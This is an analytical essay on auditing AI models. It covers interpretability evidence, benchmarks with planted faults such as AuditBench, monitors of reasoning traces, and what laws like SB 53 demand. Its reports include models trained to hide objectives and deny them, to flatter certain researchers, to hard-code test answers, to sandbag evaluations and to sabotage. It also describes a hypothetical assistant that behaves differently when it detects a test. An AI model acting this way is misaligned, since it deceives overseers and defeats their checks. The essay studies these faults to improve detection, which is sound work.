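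Language models also have more than one group of neurons that can change an answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. To find out how many neurons in such a group are necessary, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on three smaller models. Each time, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is.

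Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the preference ranged from one to eight neurons across cases. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

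*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits can perform the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, two auditors could find different circuits and still reach the same conclusion about what the model does. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) got a less reassuring result from GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model. He searched for circuits that help the model complete a sentence with the right person's name, using 15,840 combinations of published settings. Just under half produced a usable circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread through the model.

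Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common located it in late ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored how spread out they were, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore found something real, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about where it was. Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, so the disagreement isn't just about different parts that do the same job. The study covers one model and one task. An auditor who only wants to know whether a decision depends on the postcode may not care which layers are responsible.

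### When a correlation becomes evidence of a cause

Méloux and colleagues discuss a practical standard, by which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model's behaviour. A bank might accept this standard, since it doesn't need a complete or unique account of B to stop B from using postcodes. It does need evidence that the postcode affects B's decisions.

Testing an explanation on new examples gives limited evidence about what causes a model's behaviour. Suppose an auditor labels a feature "missed payments" after reading 200 applications, and the label then predicts the feature's activity on 200 more. The label probably describes well when the feature is active, but B may never use the feature. To get causal evidence, the auditor can predict the result of an intervention and then test the prediction. For example, she could predict that ablating the feature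 will reverse B's decision on 20 particular applications and leave another 20 unchanged.

Even an intervention with a random control can mislead. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons mattered when Yavuz reworded the questions or asked new ones. These results seem to show that the neurons held information about capitals.

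But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The activations hardly varied between questions, typically deviating by 0.12 from an average of about 2.5 in magnitude. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained question-specific information. The damage from zeroing neurons therefore doesn't show that they compute the answer.

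The auditor can guard against this mistake by intervening in both directions. She takes two applications that differ only in the postcode, one that B approved and one that it refused, and swaps the postcode part of their activations. If both decisions reverse, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. She should also copy the same part from an application with a different postcode of the same kind, which shouldn't change the decision. Yavuz's riddles show why such controls are needed. Patching neurons with activations from an unrelated riddle also greatly weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the original effect came from disruption and not from the new information.

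When methods with different weaknesses agree, a finding is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Dasdan and colleagues looked at individual neurons and at clusters of neurons, but both analyses relied on the same generated descriptions, so, as they acknowledge, agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may have fewer weaknesses in common, but both find correlations. If they agree on a postcode feature, the auditor has a better candidate for an intervention but still no evidence that B uses the feature.

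A narrower claim needs less evidence. If B contains a dozen other postcode mechanisms, it can still be true that this direction affects B's decisions on these 500 forms, but not that this direction is how B decides. Almost no current method could support that broader claim for a whole language model.

### Why absence is harder to show

One well-controlled intervention can show that B uses the postcode. To show that A doesn't, an auditor has to rule out every place where A might use it, every form the information might take and every kind of application that might lead A to use it.

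Spare mechanisms make this particularly difficult. Suppose an altered version of B processes the postcode in two places, and either is enough to cause a refusal. Ablating only one of them changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them one at a time will conclude that B ignores the postcode. Ablating both would show that B uses it. Yavuz could try every combination of 12 neurons, but 40 neurons have more than a trillion combinations. Earlier research that he cites also found that later layers can compensate for an ablated one, so ablating a layer may have little effect on an answer even if that layer normally contributes to it.

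Yavuz tried every combination of the 12 neurons, and in four of his 32 cases none changed the model's preference. This rules out an effective combination only among those 12 neurons and only for that way of changing them. A group elsewhere in the model might have worked.

The ratio rule from the lending example shows how strongly a failed search counts against a mechanism. Suppose an auditor's method finds a postcode mechanism 60% of the time when there is one, and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there isn't. A reported mechanism multiplies the odds that one exists by 12, while a failed search divides them by only about 2.4. Starting from even odds, the probability of a mechanism would rise to 92% after a reported find, but would still be 30% after a failed search.

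If a method found 99% of mechanisms, a failed search would be much stronger evidence that a mechanism is absent, dividing the odds that it is present by 95. The asymmetry therefore depends on how often the method misses mechanisms. Auditors seldom know this rate, and can measure it only on models whose mechanisms they already know, such as those with planted behaviours.

### Proof instead of search

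A mathematical proof could establish that a behaviour is absent without relying on an auditor's search. Sceptics sometimes reply that Rice's theorem makes this impossible. Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a behavioural property, such as ever printing "refused", and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "refused". For any program that prints nothing, someone could write a second program that runs the first and then prints "refused". The second program prints the word only if the first one finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

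Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program, including those that run forever. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. It doesn't apply to a fixed neural network with inputs of limited length and precision, because such a network has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes its calculation.

Trying every input would still take far too long, and faster methods have limits too. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that checking even simple properties of networks made of ReLU nodes is "NP-complete". No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty is that each ReLU node has two modes: it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once every node's mode is fixed, the network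 reduces to simple linear equations, but 300 nodes have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of modes.

This limit applies to the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues' method considers a node's two modes separately only when it has to, and it could often ignore many nodes. They used it on 45 networks of 300 nodes each, built for a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that one network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. The proof covers every combination of speeds and angles in the specified range, which no number of test flights could do.

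If the bank used a network of that size to decide loans from a few numbers, the bank might be able to prove that changing the postcode never changes the decision. The proof would cover ordinary applications as well as tests, so C couldn't pass, provided the inputs include whatever C uses to recognise a test. The proof would rule out the behaviour but not the mechanism, since the network might still process the postcode without this affecting its decisions.

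A language model is a much harder case. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, has more than 450,000 neurons, and much of its calculation doesn't use ReLU nodes. The auditor also has to state the property in exact mathematical terms, which is possible for "the decision is the same whatever the postcode", but nobody has yet done it for "the model doesn't deceive its users".

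## Does access to process and structure find what output tests miss?

An auditor who can't prove that a language model is free of a fault can still look for the fault in several ways. The bank could run its paired tests, read the assistant's traces and search its activations, hoping that one method will catch what another misses. This compromise between the advocates of output, process and structure works only if the methods miss different faults and auditors with more evidence reach better conclusions.

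Testing either condition requires models with known faults, so researchers train hidden faults into models and see who can find them.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One makes the model praise everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treat other users normally. Another makes it subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

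In the first training method, the model learned to imitate 3,000 conversations in which another model acted out the behaviour, and 3,000 ordinary ones so that it would otherwise behave normally. In the second, it read 40,000 invented documents about a model called PRISM-4 that had shown the behaviour in tests. A system prompt then told it that it was PRISM-4.

Models trained in either way often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would make the auditor's job too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also trained them not to admit it. The weaker method only showed the models example replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also penalised admissions. Combining the two ways of instilling a behaviour, the two ways of training models to hide it and 14 behaviours gives 56 models.

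The bank could do something similar by training copies of A to follow C's rule and mixing them with unaltered copies. It could then count how many altered copies each auditor identifies and how many unaltered copies each wrongly flags.

### A hidden objective

In the best-known trial of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others gave a model the hidden aim described earlier, of exploiting supposed biases in its scoring program. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the aim. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

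This supports wider access, but one failure by one team is weak evidence, since teams also differ in skill. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Training data belongs to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, rather than to output, process or structure as used here, and it may reveal a fault's origin more directly than anything inside the model.

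People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. In *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the job to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

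Some of that rise could come from repetition alone. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time. But the pooling agent still has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning the game. In one run, the agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the success rates may overstate the agent's ability.

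A transcript that Anthropic released shows how access to the training data can help. The agent first blamed a commercial bias. At turn 126 it searched the training data and found references to a fictional study of biases in AI training, which led it to a much better explanation. But it kept going until turn 780, and its final report lists 139 behaviours, which would take a developer a lot of work to check. Some are odd enough to be convincing, such as adding atomic numbers to discussions of beekeeping, but others, such as giving several examples when one would do, are common in language models generally.

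Other trials involve sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A low score looks the same whether the model can't do the task or won't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

AuditBench allows a much larger comparison. The auditor is an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the strongest current models. It questions a model, writes up to about 25,000 tokens, and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool set, or 896 per tool set.

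| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
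| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. But they require more control over the conversation's format than many commercial chat products allow, so an outside auditor might still need the developer's help to use them.

The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, five white-box tools raised agents' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, agents with white-box tools had a success rate three to four percentage points lower than agents without them.

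More evidence can make auditors worse if they follow evidence that doesn't help, as these agents did. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating the false confessions. The agents also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

Sometimes an agent saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between how well a tool performs alone and how much it helps an agent. A more capable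 agent might well narrow this gap.

Internal evidence did help with a model that was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. Without extra tools, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

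No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. The success rates therefore don't show how often an auditor would flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. By the earlier formula for clean runs, correctly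 clearing two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs also weren't trained in concealment, so the trial provides little evidence about models that hide their aims.

### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a trial to distinguish this from a real advantage. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car from ten listed facts, of which only one to four mattered. A third of the copies learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and the rest received no training in explanation.

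The auditing agent saw ten decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool. It then had to predict the model's other decisions. When the explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that these methods mostly detected which facts were present and their values, rather than which facts determined the decision.

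They also derive a limit on what internal evidence can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If B truthfully explained that it refuses people from certain postcodes and named them all, a probe that found the same rule would add nothing to a forecast of B's next decision, and I would be zero. The limit applies to an ideal auditor, so a real one may not benefit even when I is large.

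None of these trials comes very close to testing evidence about process. Pando's models write their explanations after deciding, so the explanations aren't reasoning traces. AuditBench compares ways of questioning a model with ways of looking inside it. Neither trial shows how much an agent's real reasoning traces and tool logs would add to evidence from outputs and structure.

### Small networks with plenty of queries

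Two studies from November 2026 audited much smaller systems. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Each network predicted the chance of death within a month. Most of the networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

GPT-6 Astra acted as the auditor. When it read the weights from its prompt without tools, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights, but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts on networks of up to 38,401 weights and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. Its results were just as good in the 18 of these 60 runs where the tool gave it the network's predictions but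 not its weights.

In another experiment, the training data understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. With the calculation tool, Astra found the affected group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. On a matching network without the bias, it raised one false alarm in six attempts, when it had the weights. A script that tried combinations of patient characteristics also found the group in under a second. However, it placed the age boundary at 70, and its designers knew what kind of group to search for.

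*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested whether a language model could find faults in networks by reading their weights, without calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of networks that screened radiotherapy requests, along with the four rules they were supposed to follow. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but it cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to answer. It cleared another tentatively, wrongly called another flawed and never reached a verdict on the last. Running all 21 networks in the main experiment on about 400,000 requests and checking the answers against the rules took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one.

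These results are encouraging for auditors of small clinical models whose developers won't release the weights, but they don't settle the argument about language models. Llama 3.3 70B has about 1.8 million times as many weights as Liu and Yang's largest network, and the difference in inputs matters even more. Their largest networks take 20 numbers as input, so testing every pair of inputs at ten values each would require at most 19,000 queries. Testing every pair of tokens in every pair of positions in a 1,000-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would require about 5 × 10¹⁵ queries.

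The tasks differ too. Nusrat and Nusrat had exact rules to check against, whereas AuditBench's agents had to work out what was wrong without a specification. A network that receives only a patient's measurements also has fewer cues that someone is testing it than an agent with access to a company's email has.

### Access helps more with some questions than others

Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the program that analysed the results. Their auditor was a small neural network that they trained on examples with known answers.

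The first task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and a larger program helped much more than access to the classifier's internals. This makes sense, because that difference is defined by the outputs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the auditor's program gives a random dishonest response a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so did programs given only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, however many queries they had. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the classifier's internal layers added about another 0.11 in total. The developer reports the internal values in this setup, whereas an auditor with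 the weights could run the classifier on the original input and compare the results.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to activations, 0.92 with only 100 examples but access to the layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to that layer. Access to further layers added little.

The advantage mostly disappeared on kinds of lies that the auditor's programs had not been trained on. The programs had learned from models whose system prompts sometimes told them to lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on new lies of that kind, but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model pretending not to know something. For one kind of lie, more access made performance worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the programs had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction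 to lie. An auditor who reported 0.99 as the accuracy of "lie detection" would therefore greatly overstate how well the programs detect lies that models tell without being instructed to.

### When two methods are better than one

Suppose two methods each miss 30% of faulty models, and the auditor investigates any model that either method flags. If the misses are independent, both methods miss a fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they miss exactly the same models, the second method adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 30%. In general, when both methods have the miss rate m, the joint rate is

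m² + ρ · m(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the joint rate is 19.5%. It can also fall below 9%, if one method is strong where the other is weak.

Assuming that two methods miss faults independently tends to understate how often both miss, even when the methods have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose each method misses 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, half the cases are hard, and the misses are independent within each group. Each method misses 30% of cases overall, so full independence would predict that both miss 9%, but the actual joint rate is (1% + 25%) / 2 = 13%. Results on AuditBench's hardest models are consistent with this. For the models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

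Two output tests will both miss the fault in a system such as C if it recognises them, so their misses can overlap completely. Adding a different kind of evidence is more promising than adding another such test, but auditors need to measure whether its misses differ from those of the output tests.

In AuditBench, four models were trained to defer to users even when the users are wrong. The agent with ordinary chat identified this behaviour in 17 of 64 runs, and the agent with Petri's conversations did so in 41. For models with a planted concern for animal welfare, the figures were 60 and 37. By a rough calculation that treats runs as independent and ignores differences between models, one run of each kind would find the behaviour about 85% of the time, averaged over the two behaviours, compared with 73% for two chat runs.

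But two Petri runs would also find it about 85% of the time. For these two behaviours, nearly all the benefit of adding Petri to a chat run could have come from using Petri twice. An auditor with a fixed budget should make this comparison before paying for a second method. (Both methods here test outputs, so the numbers don't show what a white-box method would add.)

In a small example that does involve the weights, Nusrat and Nusrat planted a trigger in three networks. The trigger wrongly sent requests naming a missing body structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Reading the weights exposed the trigger in one network, and black-box testing with at most 150 requests exposed it in another. Three networks are far too few to tell whether each method finds triggers the other misses, because two methods that each picked one network at random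 would pick different ones two times out of three.

Flagging a model when either method flags it catches more faulty models but also produces more false alarms. If each method catches 70% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, this rule misses 9% of faulty models and wrongly flags 9.75% of sound ones. Requiring both methods to flag a model cuts false alarms to 0.25% but misses 51% of faulty models.

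The methods can also be used in sequence, with one raising a suspicion and another testing it. In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the agent got a subject from the internal features, then questioned the model to establish how it behaved. Anthropic's agent investigated bottled water in the same way. A probe that often raises false alarms can still be useful if testing each suspicion takes little work. Using methods in sequence is the strongest case for combining evidence, because the second method doesn't need to find the fault unaided.

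### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

All of this assumes that a method that finds planted faults will also find faults that arise in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools carry over. There are reasons to think faults from ordinary training could be either harder or easier to find than planted ones.

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training to plant a fault changes a small, recognisable part of a model's representations, while a fault that develops gradually might leave more diffuse traces. Their best tools may also have worked partly by getting the model to reproduce the material used to plant the behaviour. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, finding the behaviour in more than 80% of runs,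 and asking for users' messages revealed the Anthropic researchers on whom the flattery depended. These tools would have less to recover if a fault arose without such material.

But planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make internal methods look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation. In general conversation, they scored about 86% as well as the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate. The new models were closer to the original.

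The change affected the audit. One of the tools, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It tended to recover the hidden rule better where retraining had done most to restore the model's general abilities. Pando's finding that this tool gave no reliable benefit may therefore owe something to how Zhong and colleagues trained their models. Wang and colleagues also recommend moving the altered weights part of the way back towards the original:

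new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · altered weights.

The planted behaviour is strongest at q = 1 and absent at q = 0. A value in between can keep much of the behaviour with less damage. This makes the model more natural in the respects measured, but the behaviour is still planted.

A direct experiment would compare planted and natural versions of the same fault. Researchers could train models on programming tasks with flawed tests until some learned to cheat without being shown how. They could then train other copies of the same starting model to imitate examples of cheating until they cheated equally often. If the same auditing tools performed best on both, planted faults would be a good substitute for natural ones, at least for cheating. If the ranking changed, results such as AuditBench's would be a poor guide to which tools a developer should use.

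Developers could also keep frozen copies of models whose faults were discovered only after release. They could give auditors who hadn't heard about the faults a mix of these copies and later versions in which the faults had been fixed, and assign each auditor's level of access at random. If users had discovered all the faults by looking at outputs, the trial would favour output tests, so it should also include faults discovered through training data or internal evidence.

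Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that finds 70% of faults from one that finds 50%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 93 faulty models for each method. Testing both methods on the same models could reduce that number. Running an agent 16 times on one model, as in AuditBench, gives a better estimate for that model but isn't a substitute for testing more models.

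## What audit reports and laws can claim on this evidence

Trials with planted faults measure how well auditors find faults that exist. But developers and regulators often want to claim that a dangerous tendency is absent, and most of their evidence comes from testing outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests can't support these claims, however well auditors carry them out.

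They consider three claims: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of slipping out of human control, and that its capacity to cause a catastrophe stays within known limits. Their central argument, which fits the bank's assistant C, is that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that outputs are enough to measure bias, check robustness against specified inputs and show that a model has some capability. They also think output tests can set narrow limits on capability, which is more doubtful, because a model that deliberately underperforms would defeat those tests too.

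Seth and Sankarapu compare the access evaluators would need to produce the evidence a law accepts with the access independent evaluators routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks on this gap, four of them from the primary text. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, got the worst rating, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act got a middling one. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did partly well, because it mostly covers things that auditors can test from outside.

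The ratings don't quite follow from the definition. Seth and Sankarapu assign Article 55 and SB 53 the same level of access, queries plus documentation, yet rate them differently. They rate SB 53 lower because they read into it an unstated assumption that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives. Their objection is therefore to the claims they think the law implies, and more access wouldn't necessarily help support those claims.

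The paper surveys four evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and METR measure what models can do, Apollo Research sets up scenarios that might tempt a model to deceive, and FAR.AI tests safeguards by attacking them. Nearly all the evidence they publish describes behaviour, and none of them routinely publishes results from probes or ablations that another party could reproduce.

### A trial run for mechanistic evidence

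Seth and Sankarapu don't want laws to require such results yet. They propose a voluntary pilot, with a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons". Besides the refusal rate, the developer would supply three pieces of evidence:

1. a probe that detects from the activations when a prompt asks for such help;
2. an experiment identifying components whose removal makes the model refuse less often;
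3. a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the refusal mechanism, appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat each analysis with a fixed computing budget, on sealed hardware that keeps the weights from leaking. Someone other than the developer would set the pass marks beforehand, and the verifier would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the evidence.

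Setting pass marks in advance and requiring failures to be published are sensible, but the pilot tests the wrong kind of claim. It covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as that a model refuses bioweapons requests. It excludes the claim that was supposed to make mechanistic evidence necessary, "The model has no hidden objective". A model like C could also have a real refusal mechanism, acquired in safety training, and bypass it whenever it didn't detect signs of a test.

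The pass mark for probes comes from earlier research, in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, a flag would be poor proof that a particular response was deceptive. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them will correctly flag 950 responses in a million and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one flag in eleven will be correct.

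Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller ablation-style experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They call the full set of experiments "aspirational" for models above 405 billion, because sealed hardware can't yet run such models efficiently.

### What a regulator can decide without it

A regulator can argue that it seldom needs to know why a model behaves well. One documented failure is enough to restrict a product, and a bias audit compares results between groups without any theory of how the software works. Approval doesn't require certainty either, since regulators license medicines on trial results even when nobody knows how the medicines work.

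Seth and Sankarapu answer that medical devices and aircraft fail in relatively well-understood ways. A simpler difference is that a pill can't detect that it is in a trial. The regulator's reply therefore works well for failures that happen often enough to be counted and don't depend on whether the system is being observed. It is much weaker for rare, catastrophic failures that a model might conceal.

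Even then, the regulator has an alternative to verifying the model's objectives, which is to limit what the model can do. An agent with no route to the payment system can't misuse it, whatever it is trying to achieve. The evidence must then show that the barrier holds, and engineers can attack a barrier directly. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a reminder that barriers also fail.)

Mechanistic evidence isn't ready to decide a legal case. Auditors who choose different published settings can reach conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, and internal tools made AuditBench's agents slightly worse on its most secretive models. A legal pass mark would also give developers a reason to train models whose activations satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this risk. If their pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must substantiate, but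 governments could do that now.

### What Article 55 and SB 53 require

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers of frontier models. Most of these duties let the developer choose what evidence to use.

| Duty | What it concerns | Evidence the law prescribes |
|---|---|---|
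| Article 55: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Mainly outputs | Standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art |
| Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Properties of the model and its use | No particular kind |
| Article 55: track, document and report serious incidents | Events, and the records of them | Relevant information about the incident |
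| Article 55: protect the model and its infrastructure | The developer's security | No particular kind |
| SB 53: publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | The developer's management | No particular kind; the developer describes its own methods |
| SB 53: publish summaries of risk assessments when releasing a new frontier model | Properties of the model | No particular kind, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
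| SB 53: report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Events | The facts of the incident |

Neither law expressly requires reasoning traces or internal evidence. Article 55's first duty could come to require internal evidence, because "the state of the art" isn't limited to outputs and a future standard might add probes.

Neither law requires anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objective. SB 53 instead requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Logs and traces can support a claim that such deception occurred. But a developer with poor monitoring may have nothing to report, and it will look the same to the state as a developer with a well-behaved model.

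SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that writes "our tests found no sabotage" is less likely to break this rule than one that writes "the model does not commit sabotage". The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so Seth and Sankarapu are mistaken in saying that SB 53 has none. They are right that it dropped the independent audits in SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed.

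Regulators can accomplish a lot with claims that an incident happened. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state can try to prove that each incident happened without knowing anything about the model's activations. Evidence about what caused the incidents could matter in deciding whether they amount to a loss of control.

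### Three conclusions about GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and the safety overview published with it contain conclusions that rest on quite different evidence. This table covers three of those conclusions, and its last column gives the strongest claim that the published evidence supports for each.

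| Conclusion | Evidence | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | Outputs and process, as a monitor judged them | "In these simulated coding tasks, Astra misbehaved less often than Sol, provided the monitor caught more than half as large a share of its misbehaviour." |
| Astra is harder to monitor than Sol | Process, in tests where OpenAI could check the monitor's answer | "On OpenAI's tests, at most trace lengths, its monitor learned less from Astra's traces than from Sol's." |
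| Grading of reasoning traces didn't make Astra's traces less informative | OpenAI's knowledge of how it trained the model | "OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's traces." |

The first sentence needs its condition because the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of the other model's. That sentence also depends on false alarms being rare. OpenAI could remove the condition by planting known misbehaviour in runs by both models and counting how much the monitor caught.

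The second conclusion has the best support, because the tests had known answers. It still applies only to the behaviours OpenAI tested and the monitor it used. Outsiders can use the parts of the test suite OpenAI has published, but they would also need Astra's raw traces to repeat the comparison.

The third sentence is about what OpenAI believes, and a reader who can't see the training records can't claim anything stronger. An auditor with access to those records could state what they contain instead. Even a complete record showing no such grading wouldn't establish whether Astra's architecture was responsible.

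### Setting out the argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. System cards often leave out the argument, so readers have to guess why a test result is supposed to support the conclusion next to it.

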